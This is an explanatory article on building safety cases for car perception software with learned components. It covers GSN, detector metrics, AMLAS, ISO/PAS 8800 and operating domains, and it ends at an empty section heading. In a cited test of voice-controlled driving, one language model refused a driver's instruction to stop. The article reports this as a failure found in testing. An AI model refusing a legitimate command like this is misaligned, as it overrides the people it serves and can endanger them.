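# Building a safety case for automotive perception software that includes machine-learned models

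## Safety cases and learned perception in cars

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. A carmaker may write one for an emergency braking function or for an entire driverless vehicle, and an assessor who did not build the system then checks it for flaws. In recent cars, much of the argument concerns perception software, which turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a description of the car's surroundings. Some parts of this software are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than rules written by a programmer.

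Safety cases are older than automated driving. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require them, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The entry *safety case* (2023) in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, limits a safety case's claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". So nobody can establish that a pedestrian detector is safe in general. The same detector might be good enough for a shuttle at 15 km/h but nowhere near good enough on a motorway. For the same reason, Paterson and colleagues separate claims about safety from claims about model performance.

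### An argument in four boxes

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. Here is a toy example for the claim that a car brakes for pedestrians.

| GSN box | What it holds in this example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The car brakes for pedestrians in time to avoid hitting them. |
| Context | City streets in daylight, up to 50 km/h; one vehicle model, one software version. |
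| Strategy | Argue step by step along the chain from the pedestrian to the brakes. |
| Evidence | Detector results on labelled images, track tests with dummies, brake measurements. |

The goal is the claim. One kind of arrow links it to its context, and another runs from the goal through the strategy to the evidence, which the GSN standard calls a "solution". A real case has many more boxes, because the strategy splits the goal into smaller goals ("the software detects every pedestrian within 40 metres", "the brakes reach full force within 0.3 seconds") and each needs its own support. GSN also has boxes for assumptions and for the justification of a strategy. An assumption here might be that nobody steps out from behind a parked van within the car's stopping distance.

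Drawing the argument gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the argument true. A reviewer can ask, for example, whether track tests with adult-sized dummies support a goal that also covers children and people in wheelchairs, or whether the software version in the context box matches the one that produced the test results. Engineers also reuse proven argument structures as templates with blanks to fill in. This saves a lot of work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that a reused argument can be dangerous where it does not fit.

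### One camera frame on its way to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect.

The camera delivers a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, about 6.2 million numbers. Pre-processing software evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the image, because full-size frames are impractical for the detector. Shrinking the image also removes detail. If the software cuts the width from 1,920 to 640 pixels, a distant pedestrian's height drops from 60 pixels to 20.

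The object detector comes next and is the learned component in this chain. It outputs a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the objects in the image. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Paterson and colleagues describe detection as two steps, finding the boxes and then classifying what is inside them. Some detectors, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), do both in a single pass. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues used YOLO in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete and openly published safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. YOLO divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes and confidence scores for each cell, and then discards boxes that overlap so much that they probably mark the same object.

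A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, combines them with data from other sensors, and estimates where each object is and where it is heading. It can bridge a short gap in detections. At 30 frames per second, the car travels less than half a metre during one missed frame (33 milliseconds), but nearly 14 metres during thirty in a row. The tracker can also lose a person whom the detector found, because it can store only a limited number of objects and has to merge and discard entries.

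The planner uses the tracked objects to compute whether the woman's path and the car's path will cross. If they will, it sends a braking command to the electronics that control the brakes. The planner's only information about the street comes from the earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues, who use road-sign detection as their example, list several ways perception can go wrong. The detector may miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign. It may also read a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, so that a stop sign meant for traffic leaving a motorway could bring the car to an abrupt halt on the main carriageway.

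### How a detector learns, and how engineers count its mistakes

Most detectors are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect a training set of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is the answer the detector should give for it, here a set of labelled boxes that people or software have added. The underlying assumption is that some unknown function *f* gives the right answer for any image. To find a function *h* that is close to *f*, training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The aim of reducing the loss on the training images is to produce a detector that generalises, meaning that it also works on images that were not in the training set.

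Engineers test the detector by running it on fresh labelled images and comparing the predicted boxes with the labelled ones. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33.

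Under a common convention, a prediction is correct if its IoU with a labelled object is at least 0.5. A predicted box without a matching labelled object is a false positive, and a labelled object without a matching prediction is a false negative, or miss. The box with the 20-pixel shift therefore produces both a false positive and a miss, even though the detector did respond to the person.

Precision and recall summarise these counts. Suppose a detector outputs 12 boxes for test images containing 10 labelled pedestrians, and 8 of the boxes are correct. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, here 8 / 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, here 8 / 10, or 0.8, so the miss rate is 0.2. For a braking function, low precision tends to cause unnecessary braking, which risks a rear-end collision, and low recall tends to mean failing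 to brake for a person. The danger at a recall of 0.8 also depends on how the misses are distributed. A tracker can probably compensate if the detector misses every pedestrian in one frame out of five, but if it misses the same two pedestrians out of ten in every frame, those two are in serious danger.

Both ratios also depend on the confidence threshold that the developers choose. The software ignores any box that scores below it. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds. The next example has 4 real pedestrians and 5 predicted boxes, ranked from most to least confident.

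| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The average precision is the sum of the precisions at each row where the detector found another pedestrian, with zero for the pedestrian it never found, divided by 4, which gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. (Benchmarks differ in the details of the formula.) The car, however, runs at one cut-off, and the average precision is the same whichever one is chosen. At 0.8 this detector raises no false alarms but misses half the pedestrians, while at 0.5 it misses a quarter of them and one box in four is wrong.

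None of these figures reflects whether a missed person stood 5 metres ahead of the car or 80 metres off to the side. After building their system, Borg and colleagues reported that evaluating object detectors is unintuitive enough that a project team needs internal training in it. They also found that the formula for choosing among candidate models encodes essential trade-offs that the whole team has to agree on.

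### Data in place of a specification

A programmer can write the planner's braking rule in one sentence: if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, command full braking. A reviewer can check the code against that rule. A tester can try 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds and confirm that the tests cover every branch of the program. If the car brakes too late, engineers can find out whether the code departs from the specification or the specification was wrong.

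Nobody can write the corresponding sentence for the detector. "Report every pedestrian" is a valid requirement, but it does not define a pedestrian in terms of 6.2 million colour values. Developers use machine learning because that definition is so hard to write, and they supply examples instead. Paterson and colleagues describe this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets.

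The substitute is a weaker basis for checking. If the training images include nobody on crutches, the detector may ignore people on crutches even though no one decided that the car may do so. A wrong label acts like an error in a specification, but it is harder to find because it is among perhaps a million others. Testing has a similar limit, since a car on public roads can meet far more kinds of scene than any data set contains. Good results on 10,000 test images are evidence about similar scenes, and the safety case has to include an argument for which scenes count as similar. Borg and colleagues had a related problem with their simulated images, which they found especially limiting for negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, while real streets contain many other things that a detector might mistake for a person.

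Paterson and colleagues write that established software assurance methods do not apply to learned components, whereas Borg and colleagues say only that conventional safety standards do not fully apply. The milder claim seems to fit a whole car better, because a learned detector still runs on ordinary hardware and inside ordinary code, and the established methods work for both. For the learned component itself, engineers now have dedicated guidance, such as the AMLAS method from the University of York and the specification ISO/PAS 8800.

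### Broken, or working and not good enough

Two international standards cover different hazards of a car's electronics. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a loose camera cable, a flipped memory cell, or a programming error that freezes the tracker. It also requires a safety case argument, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes, so carmakers were familiar with the idea before learned perception arrived.

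ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns functions that work as designed but are still dangerous. For example, a detector might give a pedestrian in front of a low sun a confidence of 0.3 when the cut-off is 0.5, so the car drives on, even though the camera meets its specification and the code has no bug. The function was not good enough for that scene, and a car that satisfies ISO 26262 in every respect can still behave this way. Most of the errors that make people nervous about learned perception are of this kind. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

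In Borg and colleagues' simplified account of ISO 21448, engineers start from the requirements, judge which risks are unacceptable, and look for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function, for instance by restricting it to lower speeds, and repeat the process. The search ends with an estimate of how likely the car is to encounter an unknown hazardous scenario. That estimate is hard to defend for a learned detector, because there is no specification from which engineers could work out what might make it fail.

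*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and turns to two documents that build on them. UL 4600 is a standard organised around a safety case for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes behind it. ISO 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems.

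### Who demands a safety case

The legal requirements cover automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, and are still changing as of December 2026. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation and a companion UN Regulation, with the United States voting in favour, according to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The draft of the global regulation required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, and under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory country must then put the text into its own law or explain why it cannot. The companion Regulation is not yet in force. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than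 a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027. The EU uses type-approval, in which authorities assess the driving system against technical specifications. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added specifications for automated valet parking, the first use for which the EU intends to lift its limit of 1,500 vehicles per type a year. In Great Britain, operators in the current pilot scheme must maintain a comprehensive safety case, according to a law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*. The permanent British rules are unfinished. Ministers opened a consultation on their safety principles in June (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the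 target for the detailed legislation. At federal level in the United States, NHTSA lists no safety-case requirement among its measures, though in March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for automated driving. In California, however, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, requires a manufacturer that wants a deployment permit to describe a safety case, with its evidence, for functional safety, safety of the intended function, cybersecurity, operational safety and, as a separate item, "artificial intelligence safety".

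## How a learned component enters the vehicle's safety argument

Engineers usually divide a vehicle's safety case into modules because no single team knows enough to write all of it, and a learned component gets its own module. In the pedestrian example, the vehicle's safety case covers the steps from sensing the woman on the kerb to applying the brakes, and it includes a claim about the detector. The vehicle team writes this claim and relies on it, and the detector team has to support it with evidence about data, training and tests.

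AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the method from the University of York, includes a GSN template for such a module, with blanks in curly brackets. Paterson and colleagues word its top claim, G1.1, as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". Four context boxes fix what those words refer to:

- C1.1: the operational environment. For a car this is usually the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving function has to work.
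- C1.2: the system around the component, and its architecture.
- C1.3: the component itself, described by its function.
- C1.4: the safety requirements that the vehicle team has allocated to the component.

Another box, A1.1, records the assumption that the vehicle's safety process has correctly identified the requirements in C1.4. Nothing inside the module supports this assumption. Suppose the vehicle team required the detector to report pedestrians from 30 metres away, which is enough at 50 km/h. If the carmaker later releases the function for roads at 70 km/h, the stopping distance doubles to about 24 metres, and the time to spare shrinks to a third of a second. The car would then probably hit a pedestrian detected at 30 metres, even though the detector still meets every requirement in its module.

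For this reason Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine-learning developers to work out the context descriptions together. They also say that AMLAS needs a companion method for the wider system, such as ISO 21448 or York's own guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments.

### Patterns before AMLAS

Argument structures for learned perception go back at least to *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017). The paper concentrates on perception functions that work as designed but still get the scene wrong, and on the kinds of evidence that could reduce that risk. By 2020, researchers had published a pattern for arguing that a learned component correctly implements its safety requirements, and had tried it on a pedestrian avoidance system.

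Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. One template places a safety monitor beside a learned sensor. The monitor's "guards" check the environment, the model's internal state and its behaviour, and a recovery function takes over when a guard detects a problem. The guards in their example contain no machine learning, because the argument relies more on the guards than on the model. A vehicle's safety case built this way can make a weaker claim about the sensor, provided that the guards do not fail at the same time and for the same reason as the sensor.

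Paterson and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Adelard's, for giving no guidance on linking its argument structures to day-to-day model development. That seems a little harsh on the Adelard templates, which discuss possible evidence for each claim and include a branch on training. But AMLAS ties each box in the argument to a particular document more closely than the templates do.

### Six stages from scope to deployment

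AMLAS consists of 18 activities in six stages. The development team carries them out alongside its normal work, and every stage adds a fragment to the module's argument.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of environment, system and component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
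| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements; environment and system descriptions | Measurable requirements on the model; results of validating them | The development of the model satisfies the allocated requirements |
| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of their creation; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
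| 4. Learning | Requirements on the model; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Requirements on the model; the model; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model satisfies each requirement on it |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; platform specification | A log of deployment assumptions; a platform validation report; integration test results | The deployed component satisfies the allocated requirements |

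At the scoping stage, the requirement must not mention machine learning. For example, "Find stop signs early enough for the car to halt" would still be an acceptable requirement if the carmaker replaced the network with a database of sign positions. Below the top claim, the argument splits into a development branch, which covers stages 2 to 5, and a deployment branch.

Stage 2 turns the allocated requirement into quantities that a developer can compute, with at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, meaning performance when the input differs somewhat from the training data. The argument then has to show that the new requirements capture everything in the allocated one. Paterson and colleagues mention two common ways to check this. Domain experts can review the new requirements, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector meets them. Simulation seems the stronger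 check, since it can reveal that the vehicle still crashes even when its detector meets every requirement.

In the data stage, the team produces three data sets and checks whether they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Developers train and tune on the development data and compare finished candidates on the internal test data. Other people collect and manage the verification data, which the developers are not allowed to see.

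In the learning stage, the team trains many candidate models, which differ because training involves chance. If several pass the internal test, the team picks a "Pareto optimal" one, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses. The team also weighs how each kind of error would affect the vehicle. The development log records such choices and the reasons for them. Cost and computing limits may influence a choice as long as the team can show that the safety requirements are still met.

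Verification uses data that the developers have not seen. This set should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause errors, and Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting it with an adversarial mindset. Engineers can sometimes add formal verification, a mathematical proof that altering an image by less than a set amount will not change the output. Such proofs take a lot of computing and do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry, so verification relies mostly on tests.

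The work so far concerns a model on a developer's computer. The car's processor may need a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters at lower precision, which can make the detector worse. In stage 6 the team therefore repeats the verification on the real hardware. It also lists the assumptions that deployment depends on, such as the type of camera, and sets up a way to detect when one no longer holds.

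Some hazards become apparent only in use. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The software correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue. This would have counted as a success in a tally of correct classifications. Because of the finding, the team returned to the hazard analysis, which is an input to stage 1.

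*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development. The criticism is mostly fair. Stage 6 of AMLAS does require monitoring, but Paterson and colleagues describe their framework for assurance throughout a component's life as unfinished and list the design of suitable monitors as an open question.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and a worked example

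The car industry's own document on the subject is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production vehicles and applies wherever a safety requirement is assigned to an AI component, so it covers more than perception. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance, although ISO 21448 does not.

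Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already derived error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, even though there is no settled way to do this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. The objection applies equally to assumption A1.1 in AMLAS.

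The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs from safety requirements through design, data, verification and validation to operation. The assurance argument develops alongside these phases, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes building it as an activity that spans the system's whole life. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by BSI, takes a traffic-sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS and reuses its stop-sign case, so the example shows how the two documents fit together but is not an independent test of either.

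The requirements phase produces three work products: a definition of the input space, the AI safety requirements, and a list of known insufficiencies. The input space has a semantic part (the streets and weather in the ODD) and a syntactic part (the size, resolution and format of the images). Software in front of the detector may reject images that are too dark, are too noisy or show dead pixels, and the vehicle can then go into a safe state. The detector team may then assume that such images never reach the model. This makes the team's job easier, but the safety case now needs evidence that the rejection software works.

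In the design phase, the team justifies its choice of technology and allocates requirements to components. Hawkins starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, arguing that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. This saves much computing but adds a claim of similarity that the team must defend.

The car is to drive in the United Kingdom, but the data come from German roads, with about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign. One requirement allows only signs found on UK roads. The team meets it by removing images of other signs, but this cannot add signs that exist only in Britain. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of examples for every sign in the British regulations. There were too few wildlife warnings, so the team merged them into a single class to even out the numbers. Confusing two kinds of animal warning probably matters little for the car, but an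 assessor who saw only the entry "balanced" would not know that the detector can no longer tell them apart.

For verification, people outside the development team assemble a separate set of images, with extra ones from the extremes of the ODD. Fog is the main concern with this vehicle's camera. Hawkins requires a mean average precision (average precision averaged over the classes) of at least 0.90 and tests the selected model on images with increasing amounts of artificial haze. The model meets this requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is useful only if haze at that level is thicker than any fog the car will drive in, but the example gives no conversion from haze level to metres of visibility.

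If the real fog can be thicker, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to report the shortfall to the vehicle team, which might restrict the function to lighter fog. I think this mandatory report is among the most useful parts of the lifecycle, because it addresses the boundary between the two teams' work, which is where assumption A1.1 applies.

The example ends once the component is verified. The full lifecycle continues with integration, validation in the vehicle and operation, where ISO has clauses on collecting field data, re-evaluating the assurance argument at intervals, and retraining and re-approving the model. A separate clause covers confidence in the software tools used for training.

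Carmakers have the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for now, but it is already due for replacement. ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026 and registered two parts of a successor on 7 October, both planned as full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and the lifecycle. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Work on a companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June.

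It came out in December 2024, and published evidence of its use is limited. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied it together with ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's state of charge, a much simpler task than perception because it involves no complex sensors. In April 2025, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) found that the car industry had not yet adopted the data-driven, iterative processes that AI standards were starting to favour.

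### Process evidence and product evidence

A carmaker could complete all 18 AMLAS activities and still ship a bad detector. Critics of process-based assurance have long made this point about ordinary software, and it is partly valid here. In the AMLAS template for the learning stage, three of the four boxes of evidence supporting the claims hold the development log, and only one holds test results. A log can record the developers' reasons for their choices, but those reasons may have been poor.

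The verification stage evaluates the finished model, using test results and, where possible, proofs. A model that misses its target fails, however well its development was documented. ISO doesn't equate compliance with safety either. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for anyone to prescribe a detailed process or set of product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its remaining risk is acceptable.

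Test results also depend on process evidence. A recall of 0.95 means little if the developers trained on some of the test images, and only records of who handled the data can rule that out. These records support the tests but cannot replace them. Burton concludes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect argument is impossible at design time and that manufacturers must keep measuring performance in the field. Field results would also be the best answer to the critics. Paterson and colleagues offer none for cars and list larger real-world deployments as future work.

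### Filled in without being true

A template makes it easy to write a sentence that has the right form but is false. The AMLAS paper contains a harmless example. As evidence that the road-sign labels are accurate, Paterson and colleagues write that the staff learned to label partially obscured *vehicles*. This is surely a slip, and Hawkins's later version has "signs" instead. But a reviewer who checked only that the box contained text would have approved it.

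AMLAS partly protects against this. Its templates clearly mark the blanks and include boxes where the team must justify its approach. Paterson and colleagues also suggest a separate "confidence argument" for each context description, to show that the description is good enough, although they leave these arguments out of the diagram to keep it readable.

Bloomfield and colleagues regard templates as an aid to the user's own thinking and include doubts in the argument as "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. If the claim is that the test images resemble those from the car's camera, the discovery that the test camera sat half a metre higher is an undercutting defeater, and clear differences found by comparing the images are a rebutting one. The team must then find new evidence, change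 the claim, or explain why the doubt does not matter. The diagram records both the doubt and the team's response.

They treat evidence with similar suspicion. A test report may appear to show that a claim is true, but the case also needs a second claim that the report is trustworthy. Evidence of trustworthiness needs evidence too, and they admit that this could go on for ever, so in practice somebody has to decide where to stop.

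Defeaters help only with doubts that someone thinks of, and the people who wrote a claim are badly placed to think of them. Adelard held two workshops in 2020 to collect defeaters, with defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Independent reviewers like these probably matter more than the notation, because without them a team can fill in the defeater boxes as mechanically as all the others.

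### One network from camera to steering

AMLAS is written mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models such as large language models. But another team applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by pursuing rewards. That team had the most trouble with scoping and requirements.

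End-to-end driving, where one network maps sensor data directly to steering, braking and acceleration, poses a different difficulty. Most of a perception argument is about a list of objects, which such a network need not output. This is true even though the network may well learn offline from labelled examples, with recorded images as inputs and a human driver's actions as the labels.

This change affects some AMLAS stages more than others. Scoping still works, though the component's requirement becomes almost as broad as the vehicle's goal of not hitting pedestrians. The deployment stage hardly changes. In the requirements stage, however, a maximum miss rate within 40 metres is meaningless if the network doesn't output pedestrian detections, so the team has to write requirements on driving behaviour instead. In the data stage, a drive in which the human braked too late becomes a new kind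 of wrong label.

Verification is the part of the safety argument that changes most when a network outputs driving commands instead of detected objects. Engineers can test a detector by replaying recorded images and counting the bounding boxes it outputs. A driving network's commands affect the next image, so engineers also need closed-loop tests, in which a simulated or real car follows those commands. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in such a test, they may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect her or detected her but estimated the distance incorrectly. Developers can add an output that lists detected objects, but it supports the safety case only if they can show that the driving commands depend on the same information.

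Vision-language-action models take camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produce driving actions and written explanations. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator. They began with a hazard analysis that listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. For each hazardous combination, they rated how severe, likely and controllable the outcome would be. They also added "safe events", the expected results when the car follows a harmless instruction, because an ordinary hazard analysis covers only what goes wrong.

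This work produced two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. For example, the car should refuse if a passenger tells it to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Perception appears in the safety case as a single goal, that SimLingo processes the information from its camera properly. Neither pattern develops this goal further, so the word "properly" replaces the miss rates, distances and weather conditions that a conventional perception argument would specify. The claim about refusing instructions depends on this goal, because a network that has not detected the person behind the car would have no basis for refusing to reverse.

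Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work. Their top claim holds only in the CARLA simulator, and one of their reasons for having the car accept safe instructions is that it would otherwise collect too many penalty points there. Their procedure for building the case is to search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each lowest-level goal and attach it. The procedure has no explicit step for a goal without such evidence, so the objection about filled-in patterns applies fully here.

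*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from York and Jaguar Land Rover, describes voice recognition as well established, reports trials in which a language model explains the car's decisions, and notes that manufacturers have announced plans to use language models in automated control. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training data or training, so it cannot write the data log or the development log that stages 3 and 4 of AMLAS depend on. It must rely instead on choosing the model well, testing it in the vehicle and monitoring it.

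To see what such tests might find, Feakins and colleagues ran Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's speech and uses a language model to turn it into a vehicle command. They tried four models on 30 spoken commands, split evenly between motorway, intersection and parking scenarios. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while some that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is far too long for steering a car. One model refused an instruction to stop. The experiment covered voice commands rather than camera perception, and it was designed to show that such failures exist, without estimating their frequency. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the timings may be out of date.

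Feakins and colleagues present a safety argument in GSN that covers the hazard of delayed steering and cites both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. They acknowledge that several of its goals are incomplete. One goal calls for a safety monitor, but they write that it is still unclear how such a monitor would work.

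## The conditions under which the safety case holds

In the earlier pedestrian example, raising the speed from 50 to 70 km/h made an unchanged detector unsafe. New brakes or a different tracker can have the same effect. A safety case therefore has to state its context, meaning everything engineers take as given when they make a claim. In the AMLAS template, this goes in boxes C1.1 to C1.4 and A1.1. For a detector that has to report a stopped vehicle ahead, the context might look like this.

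| Part of the context | Example | A change that could break the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | City streets in clear summer daylight, up to 40 km/h | The carmaker allows 80 km/h |
| Vehicle | Comfortable braking at 2.01 m/s² | A heavier version brakes at 1.5 m/s² |
| Surrounding software | The tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row | An update lowers this to three |
| Model version | The exact parameters that the team tested | The team retrains the model |
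| Assumptions | All other components work as designed | The camera sometimes fails |

Paterson and colleagues also include the hazards in the context, because a detector that prevents one kind of crash may cause another.

### One detector at two speeds

The braking rate and the nine-frame tracker come from a case study by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, of a lidar-based detector in a car that drives no faster than 40 km/h. The car should brake comfortably and stop 4 metres short of a stationary vehicle. At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, it must therefore detect the vehicle at a distance of

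*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + 4 metres.

At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), this is 30.7 + 4, or about 35 metres. At 80 km/h, it is 122.8 + 4, or about 127 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

In a camera image, a car 127 metres away is less than a third as wide as it is at 35 metres and covers about one-thirteenth of the area. A lidar also gets far fewer reflections from it. A recall of 0.99 for vehicles within 35 metres is therefore almost no evidence about the faster function. The old results are still valid for short distances, but the team needs new data for longer ones, and possibly a better sensor. Evidence transfers more easily from the faster function to the slower one, though not completely, since city streets have more pedestrians and parked cars.

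The claim can also fail at the original speed. If a heavier version of the car brakes at 1.5 m/s², the required distance at 40 km/h grows from 35 to 45 metres, even though the ODD and the model are unchanged.

### An ODD is neither a scenario nor a data set

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes three domains. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers designed the system. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where the system will have to drive, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. Suppose a shuttle's ODD excludes snow, but the town that buys it has ten snowy days a year. The target domain then includes conditions outside the ODD, and the operator needs a plan for those days.

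A scenario adds behaviour and events to the ODD. "City street, daylight, pedestrians present" could be part of an ODD, while "a child runs out from behind a parked van as the car approaches at 30 km/h" is a scenario within it. ISO also calls for testing scenarios at the boundary of the ODD and outside it, to check that the system switches on and off in the right places.

An ODD also differs from a data distribution because it specifies which conditions are included but not how often they occur. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show why frequency matters. They trained a YOLO detector on driving images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection and tested it on about 24,650 labelled people. It found 65% of them overall and 65% of those in clear daytime scenes, but 58% in rain at night and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

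Herd and colleagues estimate the recall in fog at 0.25. If *r* of *n* people are found, their estimate of recall is (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2), with an uncertainty of 2 / (*n* + 2), here 0.083. Twenty-two people are too few to estimate recall precisely, but a true recall near 0.65 is very unlikely unless most of them appeared in the same few images.

Suppose a detector's recall is 0.65 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog, and the car operates in two cities inside the same ODD. If 1% of its encounters with people in the first city happen in fog, overall recall there is about 0.65. If 20% do in the second city, overall recall is 0.57. People in the second city are in more danger, even though the ODD and the detector are the same.

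The training data and the ODD can also cover different situations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real world, the ODD and the model's approximation of the ODD. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD, but a rare European sign is inside it, including when it is missing from the training images. The safety case therefore has to cover the rare sign even though the model may not recognise it.

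Salay and colleagues avoid a mismatch between the data and the ODD by defining the ODD as the conditions in the KITTI data set, which are clear summer days in a small city modelled on Karlsruhe. A carmaker would still have to decide whether a hillier city, or one with more cyclists, falls within that ODD.

### Writing the ODD down

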